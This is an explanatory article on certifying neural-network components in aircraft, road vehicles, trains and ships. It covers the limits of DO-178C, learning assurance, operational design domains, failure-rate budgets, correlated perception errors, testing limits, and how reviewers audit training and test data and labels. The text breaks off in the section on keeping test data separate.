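# Assurance of AI in aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships: model inspection, data review and human oversight

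## Why learned software does not fit existing safety certification

Safety assurance means showing with evidence that a technical system is safe enough for its intended use. In transport, official approval usually depends on it. Aviation authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada approve aircraft designs. National authorities in Europe and much of Asia approve each type of road vehicle before sale; in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards. In the European Union, the EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority authorises trains. The state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for it, and usually delegates the technical surveys to a classification society, a private body that writes rules for ships and inspects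 them.

These bodies have long experience with software, but people wrote nearly all of it line by line to meet written requirements. To make a neural network, developers instead collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network reproduces the examples. In computer vision, the resulting networks outperform hand-written programs developed over decades. But the established methods of approval start from a document that describes how the software is to do its task, and nobody has written one for the network.

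### From hazard to line of code

Aviation has the most explicit version of the conventional method, a standard called DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA, EASA and Transport Canada use it as their main document for approving aircraft software, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The series goes back to 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, dates the completion of the current revision to 2011.

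The process begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five classes of severity. Each piece of software is assigned a design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, based on the worst class it could contribute to. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide. The table shows the classes alongside the test coverage expected at each level, according to *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the testing-tool maker Rapita Systems.

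| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | As B, plus modified condition/decision coverage and a check of the binary against the source code |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | As C, plus every outcome of every decision in the code |
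| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | As D, plus every statement in the code, abnormal inputs, and the data and control links between components |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's ability to handle | Every requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

A high-level requirement for a landing-gear warning might be to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with landing flaps set and the gear up. Engineers refine this into low-level requirements that fix the sensor values, thresholds and update rate, until a programmer can write the code without further information. Each piece of code then carries a trace to its requirement. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. Checking traces in both directions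 reveals code without a requirement, which may be superfluous or do something nobody wanted, and requirements without code, which were probably forgotten.

Tests provide a second check. Engineers derive them from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests executed and which parts. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line serves no stated purpose. The Level A criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has three conditions and needs only four tests, one with all three true and three that each make a different condition false.

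Road and rail standards follow the same pattern. ISO 26262 assigns road vehicle hazards an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, and developers carry the resulting requirements through to the code. EN 50716 requires more rigorous development of rail software at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), which run up to 4.

### What a neural network is and how developers train it

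A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, its weights. It works in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers $x_i$ that arrive from the layer before by its own weights, adds the products and a further constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The output of neuron $j$ is then

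$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big).$$

In a runway detector, the first inputs are the pixels' brightness values, and the final outputs might be the positions of the runway's corners in the image. The values the network computes in between are its activations.

To train such a detector by supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect images and label each with the right answer. An algorithm runs the network on the images and calculates a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers choose the images, the arrangement of layers, the loss function and the algorithm's settings, but the algorithm sets the weights.

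Developers also divide the labelled data into three parts. The algorithm uses the training data to set the weights. Developers use the validation data to compare versions and decide what to change. (In safety engineering, validation instead means confirming that the requirements are the right ones.) They use the test data only once, for the final evaluation, when they plan no more changes. They keep the three parts separate because a network can fit the peculiarities of its training images and fail on new ones. Generalisation is performance on data the network did not train on, and robustness is its ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when the input is disturbed or unusual. For safety equipment, engineers normally freeze the weights after training, so that the model in service is the one they tested. Running the frozen model on new inputs is called inference.

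### Where the tracing breaks

A high-level requirement might be to locate the runway in the camera image from three nautical miles out, in daylight. The next step would be to write low-level requirements, but it is hard to imagine what they could contain. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers turn to networks when they have failed to break a task into small explicit requirements. If they had succeeded, they could program those requirements directly. On this argument, the obstacle comes from the kind of task as much as from the technology, so a better network would not remove it.

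Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, found the same obstacle when they applied the objectives of DO-178C to a network. The network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and they consider it practically impossible to match the value of any weight to a particular function. They also considered treating the file of weights as parameter data, a DO-178C category that it closely resembles. This category covers data such as configuration tables, which change what software does without changing its code. But developers who use it must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is feasible for a short table but which they judge impossible for a large network.

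Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the missing documents with the training data, the network's architecture and the full training configuration, since a machine-learning framework produces the weights from these together. The substitution is sensible but preserves less than it may seem to. A reviewer can compare code with a low-level requirement, but a folder of training images shows only where the weights came from, not whether they are right. Test failures also have a different meaning. Engineers treat a failed test of conventional code as a defect to explain or repair, whereas no one expects a network to handle every test image correctly.

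Randomness explains only part of this difficulty. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the output of AI systems as non-deterministic by design, so that repeating a test cannot verify it. That is true of a language model that samples its words, but a frozen runway detector gives the same answer to the same image, apart from small numerical differences between processors. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Even so, engineers cannot infer from a detector's correct answer on one photograph that it will be right on the next, whereas they know that a conventional gear warning that works at 400 feet will work at 399, because they can see in the code that the same comparison handles both.

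### Full coverage from a single photograph

Structural coverage fails in a different way, because developers can achieve it with almost no effort. The code for the formula above is a pair of nested loops that multiply each neuron's inputs by their weights, add the results, and set the sum to zero if it is negative. Those few lines are enough for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, which has a million weights.

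Processing one photograph runs both loops, so every statement executes. Among a thousand neurons, some sums will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so the single "if" takes both of its outcomes. Because the "if" contains only one condition, this also satisfies modified condition/decision coverage. One arbitrary photograph is therefore enough to reach the structural coverage required for Level A. Replacing the million weights with random numbers would leave the detector unable to detect anything, but the same photograph would still give 100% coverage.

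Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input achieved full code coverage. They conclude that a network can meet the coverage objectives, but that these objectives are not representative of it. Engineers measure coverage partly to find unintended functions. In a network, any such function would be in the weights, where counting executed lines cannot detect it.

One could instead count every neuron as a decision. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) reports that full coverage is then trivial with tanh, a smooth function with no branches, but intractable with ReLU, where each neuron is a branch. Researchers have since adapted the criterion to the connections between neighbouring layers. The same paper, which argues for measuring coverage of the input data, expresses doubt that this helps much, because nobody can fix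 in advance what an individual neuron will stand for, as a programmer can when writing a condition in ordinary code.

Level D is the one place in DO-178C where these problems do not block approval. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Developers need no evidence about low-level requirements at Level D, so the missing traces do not matter, and ordinary tests against the high-level requirements complete the case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has agreed to a means of compliance at this level for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The route is legitimate, but it does not solve the problem at Level C and above, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply.

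### The industry's own account of the gap

Manufacturers reached much the same conclusion. In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineering, set up a joint committee with members from industry, universities and the authorities. For its statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988 / EUROCAE ER-022, 2021), the committee reviewed the existing standards for aviation software, hardware and whole systems, in the air and on the ground, to see whether they were compatible with a typical machine-learning project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it found that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

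SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, summarises the gap in a few contrasts. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people have recorded, whereas machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software for others to read and audit, but they cannot directly understand the design of a complex trained model. The low-level design that training produces does not trace to the functions the aircraft needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee's full statement of the problem also includes the worry that gaps in the training data will produce unintended behaviour, and the difficulty of connecting a component with a statistical error rate to systems whose designers assumed exact behaviour.

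Employees of Airbus Helicopters, Leonardo and Collins Aerospace wrote that account. Their companies have good reason to want learned software approved, which makes the concession more credible. They add that both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns. The committee is still writing the new standard meant to address them, ED-324 / ARP6983, and its first issue will not cover Levels A and B. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

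### What there is to assess, and from where

The draft standard does specify what an assessor should examine. A model relies on other software to crop and rescale the camera image before the model receives it, and to filter the result afterwards. The committee therefore defines a machine-learning constituent (ML constituent) as one or more models together with the data processing they need, in hardware or software, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". The older standards continue to apply to everything outside the constituent.

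Developers need to define the conditions of use with equal care. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a constituent is designed to function. For the runway detector, these would include light, weather, distance and type of runway. Developers must give the range of each condition, how often its values occur, and any dependence between conditions, such as a shorter permitted distance in haze. The ODD partly replaces the missing low-level requirements, because engineers can specify where the detector has to recognise a runway even though they cannot specify how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define an ODD. The wording may also change, since EASA (2026) put a revised concept paper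 out for comment until August.

EASA calls the replacement activity learning assurance. The FAA defines conventional development assurance as planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA's definition has the same structure but refers instead to errors in "a data-driven learning process", and it adds that the constituent must generalise and be robust.

Evidence for this can come from black-box testing or white-box evaluation. In black-box testing, an assessor uses only inputs and outputs, for instance by scoring the detector on test images, and learns only about the inputs tested. White-box evaluation uses the model's internals or its history. An analyst can use the weights to calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of images, including ones that no camera has taken. The analyst can also watch the activations while the model runs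 to find out whether the detector responds to the runway markings or to the hangars beside them. A third method is to audit the training records, which cover the data, labels, settings, random seeds and software versions behind a given set of weights. According to Aravantinos and Diehl, the sequence of changes that led to a network is often the only way to understand why it turned out as it did, and developers easily lose track of which version of a dataset they trained it on. An outside assessor who has the model file can read weights and watch activations at any time, but can audit the training history only if the developer recorded it during the work.

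## Turning a safety target into requirements for the model

Engineers set safety requirements from the top down, starting with the harm they want to prevent. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and risk as a combination of probability and severity. Aviation sets a maximum probability for each class of severity. The limits are $10^{-3}$ per flight hour for minor failures, $10^{-5}$ for major, $10^{-7}$ for hazardous and $10^{-9}$ for catastrophic, according to a table from the industry's development guidance reproduced in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023).

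Until now, engineers have divided these limits only among hardware parts. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on rigorous development instead. A frozen network looks like an odd candidate for a failure probability, since it always gives the same answer to the same image. But nobody knows which images will arrive, and the network will get some of them wrong. Pai therefore defines the model's failure probability as

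$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x \Pr(x)\, e(x),$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs in service, and $e(x)$ is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The result depends on the surroundings as much as on the weights. The same model can have a higher failure probability at a foggier airport.

### From a taxiing accident to a miss rate

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area they may not enter. A network searches images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs. The hazard is that the aircraft enters a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end. The failure condition, aviation's term for the effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants, is a faulty alert, which either sounds without cause or fails to sound when the crew needs it. Because pilots also watch for the signs, the safety assessment classes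 this as minor and sets the limit at $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

Engineers then divide the limit using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the component failures that could produce it. In this case, they allot $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves the figure to get the ML constituent's share, $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.

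The last step is to get from the constituent to the model. The constituent does not rely on a single image. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's reaction time and the braking distance use up about 66 of the 85 metres from which the system must detect a sign. That leaves about 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images. The software after the network confirms a sign if the network found it in at least six of them, so the constituent fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

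$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds $p$ down to 0.1 and requires the detector to find at least 90% of the real objects in the test data, a measure called recall. Developers would need about 26,400 independent images to check that the test result is close enough to the true rate.

A constituent that must succeed 99.98% of the time can therefore contain a model that misses one image in ten. The model's requirement can be this loose almost entirely because Pai assumes that errors on successive images are independent. He concedes that this is false, because successive images show nearly the same scene, but says he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on real, correlated sequences. He also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, which he says makes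 the present requirements too optimistic.

For roads, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, start from the accident rate of human drivers on German motorways in 2019, which was one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours. Using drone recordings of motorway traffic, they estimate that a car spends about 20% of its time in situations where failing to detect the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. Severe misses can therefore be five times as frequent as the collisions they cause. A target of at most one severe collision per million hours would allow five such misses in that time.

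The same model can also be used to estimate a collision rate from a detector's measured performance. Oboril and colleagues tested a research detector that found around 90% of objects using only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Assuming pessimistically that every missed vehicle was standing still, this works out at a severe collision about every 25 minutes. A detection rate of 90% satisfies the taxiing requirement but falls short here by a factor of several hundred thousand, although a production car would combine several sensors and do much better.

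### Which misses matter

Recall is a poor basis for a safety requirement because it counts every object equally. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and fails to detect two pedestrians standing in its lane, one 10 metres ahead and the other 200 metres ahead. Both misses lower recall by the same amount. But to stop within a distance $R$, a car with speed $v$ and reaction time $t$ must brake at

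$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}.$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping for the distant pedestrian requires very gentle braking, at only 0.5 m/s². Stopping for the near one requires 16.5 m/s², but a car on a dry road can brake at only about 10 m/s². If the car has not yet detected the near pedestrian, it can no longer stop in time, but it still has many more frames in which to detect the distant one.

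*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required while the miss lasted, and each phantom object by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. In tests of three detectors on two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

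The scores can also reverse a ranking. For cars in one dataset, a detector that combined lidar with cameras produced far fewer phantoms than a lidar-only detector (3,440 against 36,239) but more critical misses (919 against 696). Part of the difference may arise because Kaul and colleagues ran all the detectors at a single confidence threshold, which gave each a different balance between misses and phantoms. Their check for possible collisions also ignores lanes, and about 90% of the critical missed cars in that dataset were outside the vehicle's path. They recommend the scores for finding failures worth investigating, but not for certification.

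*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups simpler measures by whether they use time, distance or reachability, meaning whether two road users could meet given how they can move. The best known is time to collision, which dates from 1972 and in its simplest form divides the distance between two road users by their closing speed. Distance measures are the easiest to write into a requirement because they directly give a cut-off, such as the braking distance plus a margin, within which the detector must find everything.

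None of these measures accounts for who would be hit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector found five of nine road users (56% recall) and made no false detections (100% precision). The proposed safety score was zero because the detector missed a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed. *EPSM* (2025) similarly combines time to collision with the severity of the impact. Such scores identify the scenes that matter most, but a requirement must also include a limit on how often they may occur.

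### Misses in a row

A car can usually drive safely despite missing an object in one frame, because a tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, keeps a record of where the object was. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Accidents thus depend on runs of misses, but developers usually measure errors in single frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that developers state a formula relating single-frame errors to runs of misses. Where necessary, they would state a separate version for each operating condition, because rain, for example, can change how errors follow one another.

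The simplest formula assumes independence. If a detector misses one frame in 1,000, the probability of missing three given frames in a row is then $0.001^3 = 10^{-9}$, which looks good enough for the most critical functions in aviation. Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The probability becomes

$$0.001 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.00081,$$

or about 8 in 10,000. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, but three misses in a row are 810,000 times as likely. For the fourteen misses that end in a crash, independence gives $10^{-42}$ and the correlated detector about 2.5 in 10,000.

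This kind of correlation is to be expected. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the inputs on which software fails tend to lie close together. A vehicle's inputs change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, they stay there for a while, as when a low sun shines into the camera for several seconds.

In the taxiing example, a network with a miss rate of exactly 10% meets Pai's requirement. If 90% of its misses are again followed by another, the chance that it misses the sign in all 12 images is $0.1 \times 0.9^{11}$, or about 3%. That is more than 150 times the constituent's entire allowance, before counting the cases with seven to eleven misses. Checking for 90% recall is therefore not enough, and verification has to cover whole encounters with a sign.

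In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), one simulated vehicle followed another. Detecting the lead vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. The motorway model of Oboril and colleagues does not yet account for gap length. They acknowledge that it treats one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames as equally dangerous.

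### How much failure-free testing a target requires

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. It will pass all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$ need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

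The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Demonstrating Pai's limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ would take 15,000 separate encounters with signs, all successful. The rule gives the following for limits per hour:

| Maximum failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 4 months |
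| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 34 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

ISO 21448, the road standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations without any fault, states the same formula in terms of the distance to be driven. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that a system fails this version of the test if a single hazardous event occurs. Developers cannot simply drive further to make up for the event, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system.

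Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing even for software without machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered ordinary software with a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, with 10,000 copies under test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Testing faster than real time helps if a system receives one input a day, but flight controls process ten or more a second, and someone must also establish whether each output was right. Splitting the target between redundant systems doesn't solve the problem either. Multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can demonstrate independence at such low rates.

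Correlation between frames further weakens the evidence from testing. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but if the car followed the same lorry throughout, the video is closer to one independent trial than to 36,000.

Evidence from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares two ways of supporting a claim about fatal accidents. The classical calculation needs 275 million miles without a fatality, while a Bayesian one, which starts from the assessor's justified confidence before the test, needs 69 million in the same example. That confidence has to come from sources other than the test driving, such as the development process or an analysis of the model. Salako and Zhao warn that if assessors start with too little confidence and doubt that trials are independent, a long run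 of successes will eventually make them less confident. This happens because a system with rare but long bouts of failure would also produce such a run, whereas a few isolated failures would be evidence against clustering.

Black-box testing alone can support the taxiing alert and, with a large fleet, a limit of about $10^{-5}$ per hour, but it cannot establish the rates required in aviation for hazardous and catastrophic failures.

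### Writing down the operating conditions

A failure rate means little until developers define the ODD in which it applies. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes writing the ODD as tables. Developers first describe how people will use the system, then the conditions in which the whole system operates, and from these derive the ODD of the ML constituent. For the runway detector, part of the last table might look like this, with invented figures:

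| Condition | Permitted range | Expected proportions | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 0.3 to 3 nautical miles | Even along the approach | At most 2 miles in haze |
| Light | Daylight | 80% high sun, 20% low sun | No low sun ahead in haze |
| Weather | Clear, haze or light rain | 90%, 1% and 9% | Visibility limit applies to all three |
| Runway | Paved, with painted markings | 70% asphalt, 30% concrete | No snow cover |

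The proportion of approaches flown in each type of weather affects the detector's overall failure rate. Suppose the detector fails on one approach in 10,000 in clear weather or rain and on one in 100 in haze. With haze on 1% of approaches, its overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. At an airport with haze on 10% of approaches, the same detector fails on about 11 in 10,000. The data review covers whether the test images match these proportions.

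The last column is the hardest to fill in. Experts can usually give the range of each condition, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider many of the connections between conditions almost impossible to define in advance, for instance where they depend on the weather. They derive the ODD from recorded operations instead. Each recorded state $x_i$, such as a combination of altitudes and climb rates, becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into a single score for any new state $x$:

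$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers choose what share of valid states they are willing to exclude, for example 10%, and use held-out recordings to set the threshold to match. If they also have examples of states that must stay outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bell curves until those states score below a fixed limit.

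Christensen and colleagues tested the method on research versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They already knew the correct ODD for these versions. They used 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test states that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the 10% setting it included only 59% of the valid vertical states and 46% of the valid horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

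An ODD this narrow may look safe in analysis, but it causes problems in operation. The system has to hand over to a pilot or a fallback in conditions it could have handled, and each handover carries its own risk. The system also needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the ODD. Developers may be tempted to draw the boundary tightly because excluding haze makes the required failure rate easier to meet, even though haze remains just as common.

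Drawing the ODD too wide is the more dangerous error, because the claimed failure rate then covers conditions that nobody has tested. A common shortcut, taking the convex hull of the data (the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded state), makes the ODD too wide by including combinations that never occur or are unsafe. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data and declared it out of bounds, the hull still accepted 55% of the test states from that region. Their own method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it had examples of states to exclude.

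Even an accurate outline of the data shows only where vehicles have operated, not where they are safe. If crews regularly fly in a dangerous combination of conditions, an ODD derived from their recordings will include it. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the derived ODD as a supplement to the experts' version and rely on a separate safety analysis to show that the system is safe within it.

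## Reviewing the training and test data

Once developers have written down the ODD, they need training and test data that match it. Reviewers check both datasets, because errors in the training data can make the model behave badly, and errors in the test data can make its measured failure rate lower than the real one.

Three documents, none of them law, describe how to review training and test data. EASA's concept paper covers aviation. The classification society Bureau Veritas covers ships in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers series-production road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's requirements and applies many of them to an illustrative stop-sign detector for British roads.

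EASA expects developers to derive data quality requirements from the ODD, then work through seven objectives, DM-01 to DM-07, for collecting, labelling, preparing, dividing and verifying the data. Bureau Veritas asks mainly for records of each dataset and each processing step. ISO/PAS 8800 puts more weight on possible harm, and developers must look for weaknesses in the dataset, find their causes and work out whether they could violate a safety requirement. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), such analysis can lead to new requirements for data collection and testing.

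| | EASA | Bureau Veritas | ISO/PAS 8800, as applied by Hawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Enough data in every part of the ODD | Example given: fill in missing values | Every viable combination of listed conditions |
| Labels | Must meet written annotation requirements | Qualified labellers, with review and cross-checks | Trained labellers, with random checks |
| Separation | Test set shares nothing with training or validation sets; less strict for low-criticality uses | Training set shares nothing with the other sets | People outside the development team build the verification set |

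The first row could cause confusion, because a supplier who tells Bureau Veritas that a dataset is complete may mean only that it has no blank fields. The guidelines do call for data from diverse operating conditions, but under a different heading, "real-world representation".

### Requirements and sources

Reviewers read the data requirements before they look at any images. EASA expects these to include the accuracy, resolution and origin of the data, the labelling process, and the separation between datasets. If a requirement is so vague that no dataset could fail it, reviewers report that as a finding. In Hawkins's example, the images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera. The developers used a different camera and justified it by its identical resolution and comparable performance. Their justification doesn't address the camera's position on the vehicle,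 which a note in Hawkins includes in the requirement. If the requirement set limits on mounting height and angle, a reviewer could measure whether the data met them.

The roughly 52,000 images in the example came from German roads and showed 43 classes of sign. Another requirement allows only signs found on UK roads, so the developers removed the others. The data still lacked British signs that aren't used in Germany, although a further requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations. Warnings about particular kinds of wildlife were rare in the data, so the developers merged several of those classes into one. Merging balances the numbers, but the detector can no longer tell those signs apart. This hardly matters for wildlife warnings but would for speed limits, so reviewers should check how developers balanced the data as well as whether they did.

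The reviewer next checks where the data came from. Bureau Veritas asks for each dataset's source, owner, usage rights, collection dates, earlier processing and known biases. Its sample form describes 50,000 images for detecting vessels, most of them taken in daylight, and a set of ship-tracking records with few small vessels. If the ODD includes night-time operation or harbours full of small boats, these gaps in the data are findings. The form also lists the tracking data as licensed for non-commercial use, which a reviewer would have to query on a commercial ship.

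Developers often buy or download data and may not know its full history. EASA allows them to treat a later stage as the data's origin if they explain how they managed the source up to that point. This is practical, but reviewers then cannot trace an error back beyond that stage.

### Auditing the labels

Reviewers inspect the written labelling instructions, the labellers' qualifications and the results of any cross-checks. Hawkins observes that errors become more likely as a labelling team grows, because people's practices diverge. Partly hidden signs are a typical case. The stop-sign example requires a box around the whole sign, but a labeller might box only the visible half. Developers commonly score a detector by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. A detector that correctly outlines the whole sign would score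 only 0.5 against that label, whereas Bureau Veritas's sample evaluation report requires an average of at least 0.75.

Neither EASA nor Bureau Veritas sets a maximum rate of label errors, so developers must choose one and show that they meet it. They usually do this by having a second expert check a random sample. By the 3/p rule used for failure-free testing, if the expert finds no errors in 300 labels, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. One error in the sample raises this limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

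The calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only half of them, the limit rises to 2%. The result applies only to the dataset as a whole. If 1% of the images show haze, a sample of 300 labels will contain about three from haze, too few to assess labelling in the conditions where labellers struggle most. Reviewers who want the same assurance for haze need to check another 300 labels, all from hazy images.

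Sampling labels also cannot reveal objects that nobody labelled, so the checker has to sample whole images and search them afresh. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labelled pedestrians and another 50 whom the labellers missed, mostly because they were hard to see. If a detector finds 950 of the labelled pedestrians and 10 of the unlabelled ones, its reported recall is 95%, but its true recall is 91.4% (960 of 1,050). The 10 unlabelled pedestrians it found also count as false alarms.

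Label quality matters more when a model is permitted fewer errors. Pai's taxiing detector may miss one sign in ten, so if 1% of the labels are wrong, the measured miss rate shifts by at most one percentage point. But if a model may fail on only one image in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 images with 1% of its labels wrong contains 100 label errors for the one permitted model error. Developers can re-examine only the images on which the model and the label disagree, which takes much less work than rechecking everything but misses images where both are wrong in the same way.

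When software labels the data, the labels and the detector being tested are more likely to share errors. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how carmakers use large models to label video and lidar data automatically, with people checking difficult cases such as bad weather or road users blocking one another from view. If the labelling model and the detector both overlook a cyclist in the rain, the test records no error. Reviewers should therefore ask that people label part of the test set without seeing the software's suggestions.

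### Cleaning without removing the hard cases

Developers next convert units, crop images, fill gaps and remove faulty records. Bureau Veritas wants the purpose, method, acceptance limits and justification for each step. EASA wants every operation to be reproducible and the finished dataset to be traceable to the source data. A reviewer can test this by rerunning the recorded steps on the original files. If the result differs from the dataset the developers used, someone has made a change without recording it.

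Removing outliers (values far from the rest) needs particular care. A ship that appears to turn implausibly fast may have a faulty transmitter, or it may be avoiding a collision. EASA lists mistakes in removing "presupposed outliers" as a source of error in a dataset. In Bureau Veritas's sample form, "outliers and erroneous sensor readings" had been removed from the ship-tracking dataset before the developers received it. The form lists this as routine earlier processing, but a reviewer should ask to see the discarded records or the rule for discarding them.

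Filling gaps can introduce errors too. EASA gives the example of radar points missing from an aircraft's trajectory, and mentions deleting the record or inserting a value, generally the mean of the dataset. The mean would be a poor choice for a trajectory. If an aircraft is descending from 3,000 to 2,000 feet and the average altitude in the dataset is 18,000 feet, inserting the mean would make it appear to climb 15,000 feet and drop back between two radar sweeps. Interpolating between the neighbouring points gives a far more plausible 2,500 feet.

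Reviewers also compare how data is processed for training and on board. Bureau Veritas asks for the processing to be identical as far as practicable. If the training software sharpens each image and the vehicle's software does not, tests on sharpened images will not measure how the model performs in the vehicle.

### Keeping the test data separate

Under DM-06, developers divide the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test set share no data points with the other two. This rule is necessary but does not prevent all leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during development.

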